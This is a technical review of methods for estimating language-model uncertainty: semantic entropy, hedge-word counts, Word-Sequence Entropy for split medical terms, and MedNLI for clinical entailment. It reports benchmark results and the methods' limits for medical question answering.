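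The experiments used five question sets to test whether uncertainty could identify wrong answers: TriviaQA, CoQA, SciQA (science questions), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need some unstated reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). The software marked a reply as right if it contained the reference answer. On 200 TriviaQA replies, this rule accepted 85.0% and human markers accepted 87.5%. On SciQA, the rule accepted 65.0% and the humans accepted 77.0%.

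A sixth set, SelfAware, pairs unanswerable questions (the researchers' example is "What color iPhone did Einstein prefer?") with similar answerable ones. The researchers tested whether the uncertainty score identified the unanswerable questions, whatever the model replied.

### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

The table gives the AUROC of each score for the RLHF models.

| Test | Negative log-likelihood | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | Hedge words |
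|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers: TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Wrong answers: SciQA | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Wrong answers: CoQA | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Wrong answers: StrategyQA | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Wrong answers: GSM8K | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Average for wrong answers | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Unanswerable or answerable: SelfAware | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

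Semantic entropy scored an average of 0.69 at detecting wrong answers, while hedge words scored 0.53, which is little better than guessing. Predictive entropy had the same average as semantic entropy, so grouping answers by meaning brought no overall benefit, although it helped slightly on three of the five sets. Results varied a lot between sets. Hedge words did as well as any other score on StrategyQA but fell below 0.5 on CoQA, where right answers tended to contain slightly more of them than wrong answers did.

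SelfAware reversed the order. Hedge words reached 0.75 at separating unanswerable questions from answerable ones, while semantic entropy reached 0.60.

The most informative comparison is in an appendix, where Tomani and colleagues excluded the questions that the model had answered correctly. They then tested how well each score separated answerable questions the model got wrong from unanswerable ones. Hedge words had an AUROC of 0.72, while the two entropies scored 0.46 and 0.47, no better than chance.

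The average counts show the same pattern. Replies to unanswerable questions averaged 4.79 hedge words, and replies to answerable questions averaged 1.67. Wrong answers to answerable questions averaged 1.92, only slightly more than the average for all replies to answerable questions. So Llama 2's hedging depended much more on whether the question was answerable than on whether its answer was wrong.

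### What withholding answers achieved

On TriviaQA, withholding the 5% of answers with the highest semantic entropy raised the RLHF model's accuracy from 84.4% to 86.0%. Withholding the top 25% raised it to 92.6%. About 16 of every 100 answers were wrong, which implies that the 25 withheld answers included about 10 wrong ones and 15 right ones. That could be a good trade if the system passes the withheld questions to a person, but a poor one if it leaves them unanswered.

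A filter based on a threshold number of hedge words caught about half of the unanswerable questions but also refused 10% of the answerable ones. Its usefulness depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If 5 questions in 100 were unanswerable, it would catch two or three of them and refuse nine or ten questions that the model could have answered.

Tomani and colleagues describe this result as avoiding half of hallucinations, which seems too strong because they labelled questions as unanswerable rather than replies as false. A reply explaining that Einstein died long before the iPhone existed is a good answer, and withholding it doesn't prevent an error.

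The researchers also found that statistical uncertainty could help identify unsafe replies from RLHF models.

### Why the two signals differ

When a model's answers vary between G12C and G12D, their entropy is high, but the model can still word each one confidently because most statements of fact in the training text have no hedge.

The wording of a question about the colour of Einstein's iPhone shows that it has no answer. If a model responds every time with the cautious language that usually follows such questions, as it may, semantic entropy is low. If it invents a different colour each time, semantic entropy is high. A mixture of these two cases would explain why entropy was such a poor predictor of which questions were unanswerable.

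Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that semantic entropy and wording can disagree in either direction in Llama 3.1 8B. They used another language model to score how uncertain each reply sounded. When Llama declined a TriviaQA question on every attempt, its replies sounded very uncertain but had low semantic entropy. Many of its wrong answers had high entropy but sounded confident.

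The same team found a direction in the model's internal activations that controls how much it hedges. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, averaged them separately for the questions that got the most and the least cautious replies, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the activations made replies more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction computed from TriviaQA also worked on two other question sets. The model produces these activations before it writes any of its answer, so its caution must depend at least partly on the question, which fits the pattern in Llama 2.

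### What feedback training changed

RLHF made Llama 2's answers less varied and gave them higher probabilities. On the SelfAware questions that the models answered wrongly, average predictive entropy was 10.3 for the base model and 4.6 after RLHF.

Semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones about as well after RLHF as before, with an average AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.68 for the base models. This is compatible with a general drop in entropy, because entropy can fall for every question and still be higher for the wrong answers. Results varied by dataset, with AUROC rising from 0.78 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and falling from 0.89 to 0.78 on CoQA.

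RLHF also improved the signal from hedge words on SelfAware, from 0.69 to 0.75. This is a little surprising, because people seem to dislike hedging. According to *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues found that the preference data used in RLHF is biased against hedged text, and that deployed models are reluctant to express uncertainty even when they are wrong. RLHF does not appear to have made Llama 2 hedge less. Its wrong answers to SelfAware questions averaged 1.75 hedge words before RLHF and 1.92 after.

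Preference training can make entropy less useful as a measure of uncertainty than it did in Llama 2. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single group, so semantic entropy couldn't rank these questions. The entropy of the individual token distributions still had an AUROC of 0.60 on them, which is weak but better than chance (0.5).

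How often this happens depends heavily on the model. Liu compared versions of Qwen3-14B and found that the answers formed a single group for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the trained one. For trained models from other families, the figure was between 0.5% and 5.5%. In one family where Liu could compare successive training stages, most of the loss of variety came from preference training, not from the earlier stage in which the model imitates example replies. The finding that RLHF preserves the ranking of errors is therefore best treated as a result about Llama 2. Anyone planning to use semantic entropy with another model should first check how often its answers to a question form a single group.

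Scores that use only one answer don't depend on variety among answers in this way. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared base and trained versions of Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Training improved the calibration and discrimination of token probabilities, stated confidence and hedging.

### Problems with counting words

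A count of hedge words is a crude measure of expressed uncertainty. "There is no record of Einstein owning a phone" rejects the question without a hedge, while "Sotorasib may cause diarrhoea" contains "may" but states a known side effect. The count is also not adjusted for length, so a longer reply can score higher without expressing more doubt. Some of the difference on SelfAware could come from longer explanations of why a question has no answer.

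The marking rule may have put hedge words at a disadvantage on the other sets. A reply such as "It could be Paris or Rome" contains the reference answer and would count as right, although the hedge is justified. It isn't clear how often this happened.

Fixed lists of hedge words also miss a lot. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a list that covers only common expressions and leaves specialised vocabularies to future work. That is a serious gap for medicine, where words such as "possible" and "likely" can be part of the diagnosis.

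None of the six question sets was designed to test clinical language. SelfAware's unanswerable questions also differ from the ones that would worry clinicians most. Nobody could answer the question about Einstein's iPhone, but the question about taking ibuprofen becomes answerable once the user mentions an ulcer. A model that hedges when a premise is absurd might not hedge when a detail is missing, so we need separate evidence on whether models decline medical questions when they should.

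The models are also very old. Semantic entropy did worse than guessing on GSM8K, but that may be due more to Llama 2 than to arithmetic. On the same problems, Liu measured an AUROC of 0.72 for the token entropy of a newer 14-billion-parameter model.

### Does newer models' hedging identify errors?

Tao, Yeh and colleagues addressed the problem of fixed lists in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). They collected thousands of hedged sentences, asked people to rate how confident each one sounded from 0 to 100, and trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its predictions were typically within about 7 points of the average rating. People disagree about individual sentences, though. The researchers consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

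They then used this model to score answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table gives the AUROC for identifying wrong answers under an ordinary prompt and under one that told the answering model to hedge when uncertain. The last column is for semantic uncertainty, which they calculated from repeated answers.

| Model | Hedging, ordinary prompt | Hedging, told to hedge | Semantic uncertainty |
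|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

With an ordinary prompt, five of the seven models scored 0.55 or below, much like Llama 2 with its simple word count, so the poor result for wrong answers was probably not due only to the word list. Telling the models to hedge helped all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved a great deal. Some of the discrimination must come from outright refusals, which the researchers scored as zero confidence.

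The MMLU-Pro study, which covered 80 models, also found that prompted hedging could be useful, as it beat both token probabilities and stated confidence on calibration and discrimination. Some of the small models' apparent success was accidental, because they often failed to follow the instructions and the language model judging their replies rated these failures as uncertain. Many of the answers were wrong anyway, so the ratings looked accurate.

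Training can partly replace the instruction. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on example answers whose hedging matched the model's own semantic uncertainty. Under the ordinary prompt, the model's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open. It rose only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA, although the 200 training questions came from that dataset (they were excluded from the test).

### Does hedging match internal uncertainty?

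A model has what Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty if it hedges whenever it is likely to give a conflicting answer on another run, even if its hedges don't identify errors. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models don't do this reliably.

Ji and colleagues measured the correlation between how uncertain Llama 3.1 8B sounded and its semantic entropy on three sets of factual questions. It was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. When two signals are this loosely related, each may contain information the other lacks. Combining them usually detected errors better than either alone, but often only slightly. For Llama 3.1 on PopQA, the AUROC was 0.71 for semantic entropy, 0.62 for wording and 0.76 for both.

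They also used the hedging direction to make replies sound less certain when semantic entropy was high. Averaged over the three sets, confident wrong answers from Llama 3.1 fell from 32% of replies to 22%. Correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%, and refusals rose from 19% to 28%.

A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way, for example by writing "perhaps" only when it is fairly sure. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 question sets. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence. For each hedge, they averaged the internal confidence of the sentences containing it. A sentence's internal confidence is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict it.

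Answers with different hedges had similar average entropy. Within a question set, the standard deviation of these averages across hedges was typically between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model. The averages also shifted between sets, so "probably" may not mean the same thing in different subjects.

The order of the hedges looked more stable, but much of that stability depended on Liu and Cohan counting the absence of a hedge as one of the options. When they removed that option, the rank correlation between question sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, and it also fell substantially for most of the other models they report in detail. The clearest distinction was between hedging and not hedging, which suggests that whether a reply contains a hedge may be more informative than which hedge the model chose.

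Hedging can also become more common without any loss of internal confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with and without extra training on long chains of reasoning written out before an answer. On a set of graduate-level questions, the extra training lowered the decisiveness of the model's language from 0.80 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, while confidence calculated from its token probabilities rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. The model had picked up the hesitations and self-corrections of its training examples.

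Whether a model's wording matches its internal uncertainty also depends on how researchers measure that uncertainty. Gani and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.63 between decisive language and confidence from token probabilities, but only 0.10 when they measured confidence by resampling the reasoning. The first correlation may be partly due to the hedges themselves being tokens with probabilities.

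Hedging can change with the mood of the conversation. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes earlier research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If that also happens in medical conversations, patients would get less information about uncertainty when they need it most.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, arrived at a split similar to the one in Llama 2. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, and asked each question again in different wordings and with different instructions and sampling settings. When a model got a question wrong, they put it in one of three categories. In 62% of cases, at least one variation produced the right answer. In 36%, the model was wrong every time and never expressed doubt. In the other 2%, it was never right but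 expressed uncertainty at least once. (They call the second category "confabulation", the word that Farquhar and colleagues use for errors that change from run to run.)

Methods that look for uncertainty in the wording were best at detecting the third category and worst at detecting the second, because an error stated without doubt contains no expression of uncertainty to detect. Methods that use the model's internal states did better on these persistent errors.

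When Kim and colleagues added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of persistent, confident errors fell from 36% to 4%, and the share with expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. A single admission of ignorance among all the variations was enough to move a question between categories, so a user who asks only once would see a smaller benefit. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the persistent errors that remained, compared with about a third before the instruction.

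## Word-Sequence Entropy: medical terms split into fragments

Most of the tests described so far used everyday questions with answers made of common words. Medical answers contain long, rare words that tokenizers split into pieces, and a score built from token probabilities can depend on where the splits fall. The 2024 method Word-Sequence Entropy tries to correct for this by weighting whole words.

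### How tokenizers split clinical words

Whether a word stays whole depends on how often it appeared in the text used to build the tokenizer. Warr and colleagues compared GPT-2's general tokenizer, which has about 50,000 tokens, with tokenizers trained on radiology reports, which have about 10,000. GPT-2's tokenizer split "consolidation", a routine term in chest imaging, into cons-olid-ation and averaged 2.7 tokens per word. The radiology tokenizers, though much smaller, kept every word whole if it appeared at least three times in the reports.

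*Enhancing Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Embeddings* (2019) gives the example of "appendicitis", which the language model BERT splits into app-end-icit-is. This breaks up the suffix -itis, but the paper adds that it isn't necessarily a bad split.

Splitting medical terms doesn't always make a model's output worse. Warr and colleagues trained small models to write the conclusions of radiology reports, and measured how well the diseases in each conclusion matched those in the real one. On CT reports, the general tokenizer scored 0.40 and the specialised one 0.48. When the models were first trained on medical abstracts, the scores were 0.57 and 0.56. But on chest X-rays, the general tokenizer stayed about 0.10 behind. *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion to the CT result. Even when a model learns to spell a drug's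 name correctly from five pieces, though, its uncertainty score for that name can still be misleading.

### How splitting dilutes doubt

*MedEIR* shows a general tokenizer splitting "acetaminophen", the American name for paracetamol, into ace-tam-ino-ph-en. A model that divides its probability among several drug names might give the first piece a probability of 0.3. Once the model has written "ace", the rest of the name is almost certain, so each of the other four pieces might get 0.98. By comparison, a drug name that is a single token would have only one probability, 0.3.

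| Way of scoring the name | Five pieces | One token |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the surprise of the pieces | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Average the surprise of the pieces | 0.26 | 1.20 |
| Take the most surprising piece | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The model is about equally unsure of both names, but averaging over tokens makes it look far more certain of the five-token name. That name's average of 0.26 equals the score of a single token with a probability of 0.77.

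*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of how people check a model's answers, still averages the log-probabilities of a word's pieces and colours the word according to the result. Its formula would give the five-piece name an uncertainty of 0.23 and the one-token name 0.70, so a reader could easily overlook the first. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026), which deals with computer network settings, avoids the dilution by giving each word the highest entropy among its pieces.

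The effect is smaller when software averages over a whole sentence. If ten other tokens each have a probability of 0.99, the sentence scores 0.12 with the one-token name and 0.09 with the five-piece name. Most of the dilution comes from the other words in the sentence, which relevance weighting is meant to reduce.

### Evidence that splitting affects uncertainty

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured uncertainty for the same clinical terms both whole and split into fragments, and the closest evidence comes from general text.

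Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied responses from Llama 2 and Mistral models with false or unsupported passages annotated. Entropy distinguished the first token of such a passage from ordinary tokens with an AUROC of nearly 0.8. For later tokens, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. The acetaminophen example has the same pattern, with uncertainty concentrated at the start. However, the passages were typically six to eight tokens long and could contain several words, so the result isn't specific to split words. The first-token signal also varied a lot in strength between responses.

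Scoring only the first token of each word would be a poor solution. In *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?*, Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025) used GPT-2 to sample 512 complete words at each position and estimated word entropy from the samples. First-token entropy was consistently lower, and the relative gap was larger for nouns and adjectives, which make up most medical terms, than for prepositions. If a tokenizer began both "hypoglycaemia" and "hyperglycaemia" with "hyp", the first token could have almost no entropy even if the model gave the two words equal probability. Clark and colleagues suggest that larger vocabularies may reduce the distortion, which would help newer models.

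Splitting can also change the probability of the word itself. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by comparing strings on either side of a tokenizer's vocabulary cutoff. A tokenizer adds entries to its vocabulary in order until it reaches a fixed size, so strings just before and just after the cutoff are similar, but the first group are single tokens and the second are split into two. In a model with 57 million parameters, being a single token raised a string's log-probability by 2.88 nats, making it roughly 17 times as probable. With 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. In the larger model, a word with a probability of 0.3 as one token might therefore have only 0.11 as two, raising its total surprise from 1.20 to 2.20 nats.

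Adding up the uncertainty of each fragment can overstate the uncertainty about a split term, while averaging it can hide that uncertainty. Lesci and colleagues tested small models trained on English text, and it isn't clear how large the effect is in a current model writing about medicine.

A familiar word piece can also make a model confident about a drug it has no information about. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, attached real drug endings to invented stems to make names such as "dimicillin". All ten models they tested were more likely to treat an invented name as a real drug if its ending was real. They also replaced the stems and endings of 653 real drug names. For 206 of these drugs, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right definition mainly because of the ending.

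As Mo and colleagues point out, the World Health Organization standardises the endings of many drug names to signal the drug's class. A model can therefore learn what an ending usually means without knowing anything about the individual drug. It may then assign high probabilities to every word of a plausible but false description, so scoring whole words wouldn't fix the problem.

### SAR: weighting each token by its relevance

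Word-Sequence Entropy modifies SAR, the method Duan, Cheng and colleagues introduced in *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023). SAR gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to an answer's meaning. In the answer "density of an object", "density" is what the user needs to know, but the model may be much less certain about "of" than about "density".

To find a token's relevance, the software deletes it and checks how much the meaning changes. Let $x$ be the question, $a$ an answer and $t$ one of its tokens. A similarity model $g$ compares the question and answer before and after the deletion, on a scale from 0 to 1:

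$$r_t = 1 - g(x + a,\; x + a \text{ without } t)$$

The software divides each relevance score by the total for the answer, so that the weights add up to 1, and uses them to average the tokens' surprise:

$$\text{TokenSAR}(a) = \sum_t \frac{r_t}{\sum_u r_u} \left(-\ln p_t\right)$$

A second step lowers the uncertainty of answers that resemble the other samples. In tests of four chat models on TriviaQA and SciQ, this step accounted for nearly all of the improvement in AUROC. The average was 0.675 for predictive entropy, 0.678 with token weights alone, 0.727 with the second step alone and 0.724 with both.

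Deleting one token at a time is awkward when a word is split into several. Removing "ace" from "acetaminophen" leaves "taminophen", and removing "en" leaves "acetaminoph". A similarity model could give these two fragments very different scores for no medical reason. Suppose it gives "ace" a relevance of 0.2 and the other four pieces 0.6. Before SAR rescales the weights, the drug name contributes 0.29 nats. If "ace" gets 0.6 and the other pieces 0.2, the name contributes 0.74 nats.

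### Word-Sequence Entropy step by step

*Word-Sequence Entropy* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) deletes whole words instead. Its three-step method starts with five sampled answers to the same question.

The first is to measure the relevance of each word $w$. The software deletes the word and compares the two versions with two models. One gives a general similarity score, $S_C$. The other is an entailment model, whose probability of entailment serves as a second similarity score, $S_L$. The word's relevance is

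$$R(w) = 1 - \min(S_C, S_L)$$

Wang and colleagues use the lower of the two models' similarity scores because neither model was trained specifically on medical text. A model that gave every pair of versions a high similarity score would make every word look irrelevant.

The formula puts the full answer first, so the entailment model probably tests whether the full answer entails the shortened one. This test would underrate some qualifiers. "Viral pneumonia" entails "pneumonia", so the entailment model would give "viral" a low relevance score, and the method would depend on the other similarity model to correct this.

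The second step gives every token in a word the same relevance and adds up the weighted surprise:

$$U(a) = \sum_{w \in a} R(w) \sum_{t \in w} \left(-\ln p_t\right)$$

If "acetaminophen" has a relevance of 0.6, it contributes 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.77 nats. The word-level version of the score is the average of $U$ over the five answers. Unlike SAR, the method normally does not rescale the weights, so long answers can accumulate more uncertainty. Wang and colleagues rescaled them only for MedQuAD, a question set with particularly long answers.

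The third step rewards agreement. It converts each answer's uncertainty back into a kind of probability, $q_i = e^{-U(a_i)}$, and adds support from similar answers:

$$\text{WSE} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln\left(q_i + \frac{1}{d} \sum_{l \neq i} S(a_i, a_l)\, q_l\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers and $S$ is again the smaller of the two similarity scores. The constant $d$ is 0.001, which multiplies the support from other answers by a thousand. If all five answers have $q = 0.2$ and a similarity of 0.9 to one another, the bracket contains 0.2 from the answer itself and 720 from the others, giving a score of −6.58. With similarities of 0.1, the score is −4.38, and this higher score means more uncertainty. The negative values are harmless because only the ranking matters. Agreement would lower the score as much for five answers that name the same wrong drug as for five correct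 ones.

Working with words also reduces the number of deletions. At 2.7 tokens per word, five 40-word answers contain 540 tokens, so SAR would need 540 deletions and Word-Sequence Entropy 200. Word-Sequence Entropy requires two comparisons per deletion, though, so computation falls proportionally less than the number of deletions.

Wang and colleagues also examined which words account for the uncertainty before any weighting. They generated five answers to each MedMCQA question with Llama 2 7B Chat and sorted the words by relevance. Most words had low relevance, and together these words accounted for much of the total uncertainty, presumably in part because there were so many of them. Duan and colleagues had found the same pattern in answers to general questions.

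### Results on medical questions

Wang and colleagues tested seven open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on five sets of medical questions. COVID-QA and PubMedQA include a passage with each question. MedQA and MedMCQA come from medical exams, and MedQuAD covers diseases, drugs and tests. The models wrote free-form answers. For each question, the researchers sampled five answers at a temperature of 0.5 to compute uncertainty, then generated one more by greedy decoding to grade. In the main test, they counted that answer as correct if a similarity model scored it above 0.5 against the reference answer.

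The table gives the AUROC averaged over the seven models.

| Question set | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | SAR, tokens only | SAR | WSE, words only | WSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QA | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| PubMedQA | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| MedQuAD | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| MedQA | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
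| MedMCQA | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Word-Sequence Entropy had the highest average score at 0.624, compared with 0.595 for SAR, 0.585 for semantic entropy and 0.563 for predictive entropy. That is still low. On MedMCQA, a wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a right one only about 55 times in 100, and no model scored above 0.58. Predictive entropy was no better than guessing on either exam set.

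The exam questions come without a passage, so a model has to recall the answer. It's plausible that these small models often didn't know it and gave wrong answers with steady confidence, a problem that better handling of split words can't correct. The scores don't prove this, since MedQuAD also lacks passages and its results were somewhat better.

The results also depend heavily on the experimental setup. Duan and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.70 when they tested SAR on MedMCQA with Llama 2 13B Chat, while Wang and colleagues later got 0.52 with the 7B version. This difference of 0.18 is several times larger than the gain from Word-Sequence Entropy. Model size may explain some of it, and so may the choice of questions, since Wang and colleagues kept only those beginning with "what" or "which".

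### How much of the gain comes from whole words?

The fairest comparison for split terms is between the versions without the agreement step. Scoring words instead of tokens raised the overall AUROC from 0.572 to 0.595, but Wang and colleagues changed the similarity measure at the same time. The agreement steps of the two methods don't involve splitting words, and the new measure still raised their AUROC from 0.587 to 0.601. The new measure therefore probably accounts for some of the 0.023 gain from scoring words. Testing a version of SAR that kept tokens but used the new measure would have separated the two effects.

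Some evidence favours weighting words rather than tokens. Adding word weights to the agreement step raised AUROC by 0.023, while adding token weights to SAR's agreement step raised it by only 0.008. The word-level version also did much better than token-level SAR on COVID-QA when the researchers required a similarity of 0.7 to count an answer as correct. It scored 0.71 to SAR's 0.58 on a variant of AUROC that concentrates on selected ranges of the threshold.

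The way answers were marked is a larger concern. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and Word-Sequence Entropy again came first, with about 0.66 against 0.64 for SAR. But neither way of marking is reliable for medicine. "The patient has hypoglycaemia" shares three of its four words with "The patient has hyperglycaemia", so ROUGE-L would count one as a correct version of the other. It would also reject many correct paraphrases. For some combinations of model and question set, no answers counted as correct under ROUGE-L, and the researchers left those combinations out.

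In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the original answer to each COVID-QA question with the least uncertain of the five samples. The measured gain depended heavily on how the answers were marked. With Mistral, choosing by the word-level score raised accuracy from 8% to 49% with ROUGE-L marking, but only from 30% to 34% with the similarity model. Most of the ROUGE-L gain therefore probably reflects the form of the answers rather than their correctness. The word-level score adds up uncertainty without dividing by length, so it tends to select short answers, which may overlap better with short references.

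The similarity model used for marking is closely related to one that the method uses to score relevance and agreement. If both rate "hypoglycaemia" and "hyperglycaemia" as nearly the same, the software will count conflicting samples as agreeing and then mark the wrong answer as right. Taking the smaller of two similarity scores helps with the first mistake only if the entailment model distinguishes the two conditions.

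## MedNLI: recognising when two clinical phrases mean the same

Semantic entropy and Word-Sequence Entropy both use an entailment model to check whether answers agree. Most of these models were trained on everyday sentences labelled by people without medical training. This is a weakness in medicine, where many terms have synonyms and some opposites differ by only two letters.

### What grouping errors do to the score

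Suppose a model answers a question about a patient with chest pain ten times. It writes "myocardial infarction" five times, "heart attack" three times and "MI" twice. All ten answers give the same diagnosis, so they belong in one group and the semantic entropy should be 0. If the entailment model doesn't recognise the synonyms, the software makes three groups:

$$H = -(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) = 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

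If it recognises "heart attack" but not the abbreviation, there are groups of eight and two, and the entropy is 0.50.

Now suppose the question is about a blood test, and the model writes "hypokalaemia" (too little potassium) five times and "hyperkalaemia" (too much) five times. The entropy should be 0.69, the maximum for two groups. If the entailment model treats the words as equivalent, there is one group and the entropy is 0.

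A system that split synonyms and merged opposites would rate ten agreeing answers as very uncertain, and an even split between opposite disorders as certain. Merging opposites is more dangerous because it can release an answer that is no better than a coin toss, and extra potassium can kill a patient who already has too much. Splitting synonyms wastes time by sending a good answer to a person for checking.

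The two-way entailment test makes false splits more likely, because missing the entailment in either direction keeps two answers apart. If a model recognised entailment in each direction 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would merge only 81% of true synonyms.

### Training on photo captions

Two large datasets have supplied much of the training data for entailment models. For one of them, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), researchers showed crowdworkers (people recruited online for small tasks) the caption of a Flickr photo without the photo. The workers wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The caption is called the premise and each new sentence a hypothesis, and the three pairs are labelled, in order, entailment, neutral and contradiction.

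MultiNLI (MNLI) covers more kinds of text, including fiction, travel writing and telephone conversations. Kuhn and colleagues used an entailment model trained on it for the original version of semantic entropy.

Models can learn from these datasets that a sleeping man isn't running, but they get little practice with clinical terms. Crowdworkers would be poor judges of whether one diagnosis implies another, and researchers can't easily ask them to label hospital records because access to patient data is restricted.

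### How doctors built MedNLI

Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, introduced a medical counterpart called MedNLI. They took their premises from MIMIC-III, a database with the de-identified records of 38,597 patients and more than two million clinical notes. They sampled sentences from the past medical history sections, which the clinicians on their team considered the most informative.

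Four clinicians (two radiologists and two residents) wrote the hypotheses. Their instructions gave the example premise "Patient has type II diabetes". Given this premise, it is definitely true that the patient has a chronic condition, it might be true that the patient has hypertension, and it is definitely false that the patient's insulin levels are normal without medication. In six weeks, the clinicians wrote hypotheses for 4,683 premises, which produced 14,049 pairs. The researchers used 11,232 pairs for training and 1,422 for testing.

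Many of the pairs require medical knowledge. One premise reports raised ALT and AST, two enzymes measured in blood tests, and entails "patient has abnormal lfts" (liver function tests). Another describes a woman who couldn't speak but seemed to understand well, and entails that she had aphasia.

In a pilot, one radiologist labelled pairs that the other had written. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were between "definitely true" (entailment) and "maybe true" (neutral), because one doctor would think of exceptions that the other had ignored. These disagreements matter because the choice between those two labels determines whether software merges two answers. The final dataset has only one label per pair because time and money were limited.

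### Accuracy with and without general training

Romanov and Shivade trained three neural networks on different combinations of data. The simplest adds up the vectors of the words in each sentence and ignores word order. InferSent and ESIM process the words in sequence, and ESIM also compares individual words across the two sentences. The table gives the percentage of MedNLI test pairs that each network labelled correctly. Random guessing would be correct for 33.3%.

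| Training data | Sum of words | InferSent | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | 70.2 | 73.5 | 73.1 |
| SNLI | 48.4 | 49.3 | 50.3 |
| SNLI, then MedNLI | 72.0 | 71.7 | 70.6 |
| Articles from the magazine *Slate* (part of MultiNLI), then MedNLI | 72.1 | 74.4 | 72.9 |

Networks trained only on captions got about half of the clinical pairs right, an accuracy 22 to 24 percentage points lower than that of networks trained on MedNLI. Networks trained on the five MultiNLI genres did no better on the whole, with accuracies between 44% and 52%. Training on general text before MedNLI helped the simplest network slightly but often made the other two worse.

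Exposure to clinical text was more useful. InferSent's accuracy rose by 3.1 points, to 76.6%, when its word vectors were trained on Wikipedia and then on the MIMIC-III notes. Romanov and Shivade also tried to supply medical knowledge directly from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large database of medical terms and the relations between them. Moving the vectors of related terms closer together lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 2.7 points. Directing the networks' attention to related terms raised it by at most 0.3 points.

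These networks are very old. A current entailment model is pretrained on far more text before it is trained on labelled pairs, so it would probably lose less accuracy when moving from captions to clinical notes. Still, a model trained on everyday sentences can be much less accurate on clinical ones, which is a good reason to test an entailment model on medical answers before relying on it.

### Synonyms, abbreviations and implied facts

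Romanov and Shivade give examples of pairs that most of their networks got wrong, even after training on MedNLI.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Networks' label | Doctor's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No CP or fevers" | "Patient has no angina" | neutral | entailment |
| "Head CT was negative for bleed" | "The patient has intracranial hemorrhage" | neutral | contradiction |
| "WBC 12, Hct 41" | "WBC slightly elevated" | contradiction | entailment |

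"CP" is short for chest pain, and angina is a kind of chest pain. "Bleed" and "hemorrhage" are synonyms, but comparing their spellings doesn't help a model recognise this. A white blood cell count of 12 is slightly high, but the note doesn't give the normal range, so a reader has to know it.

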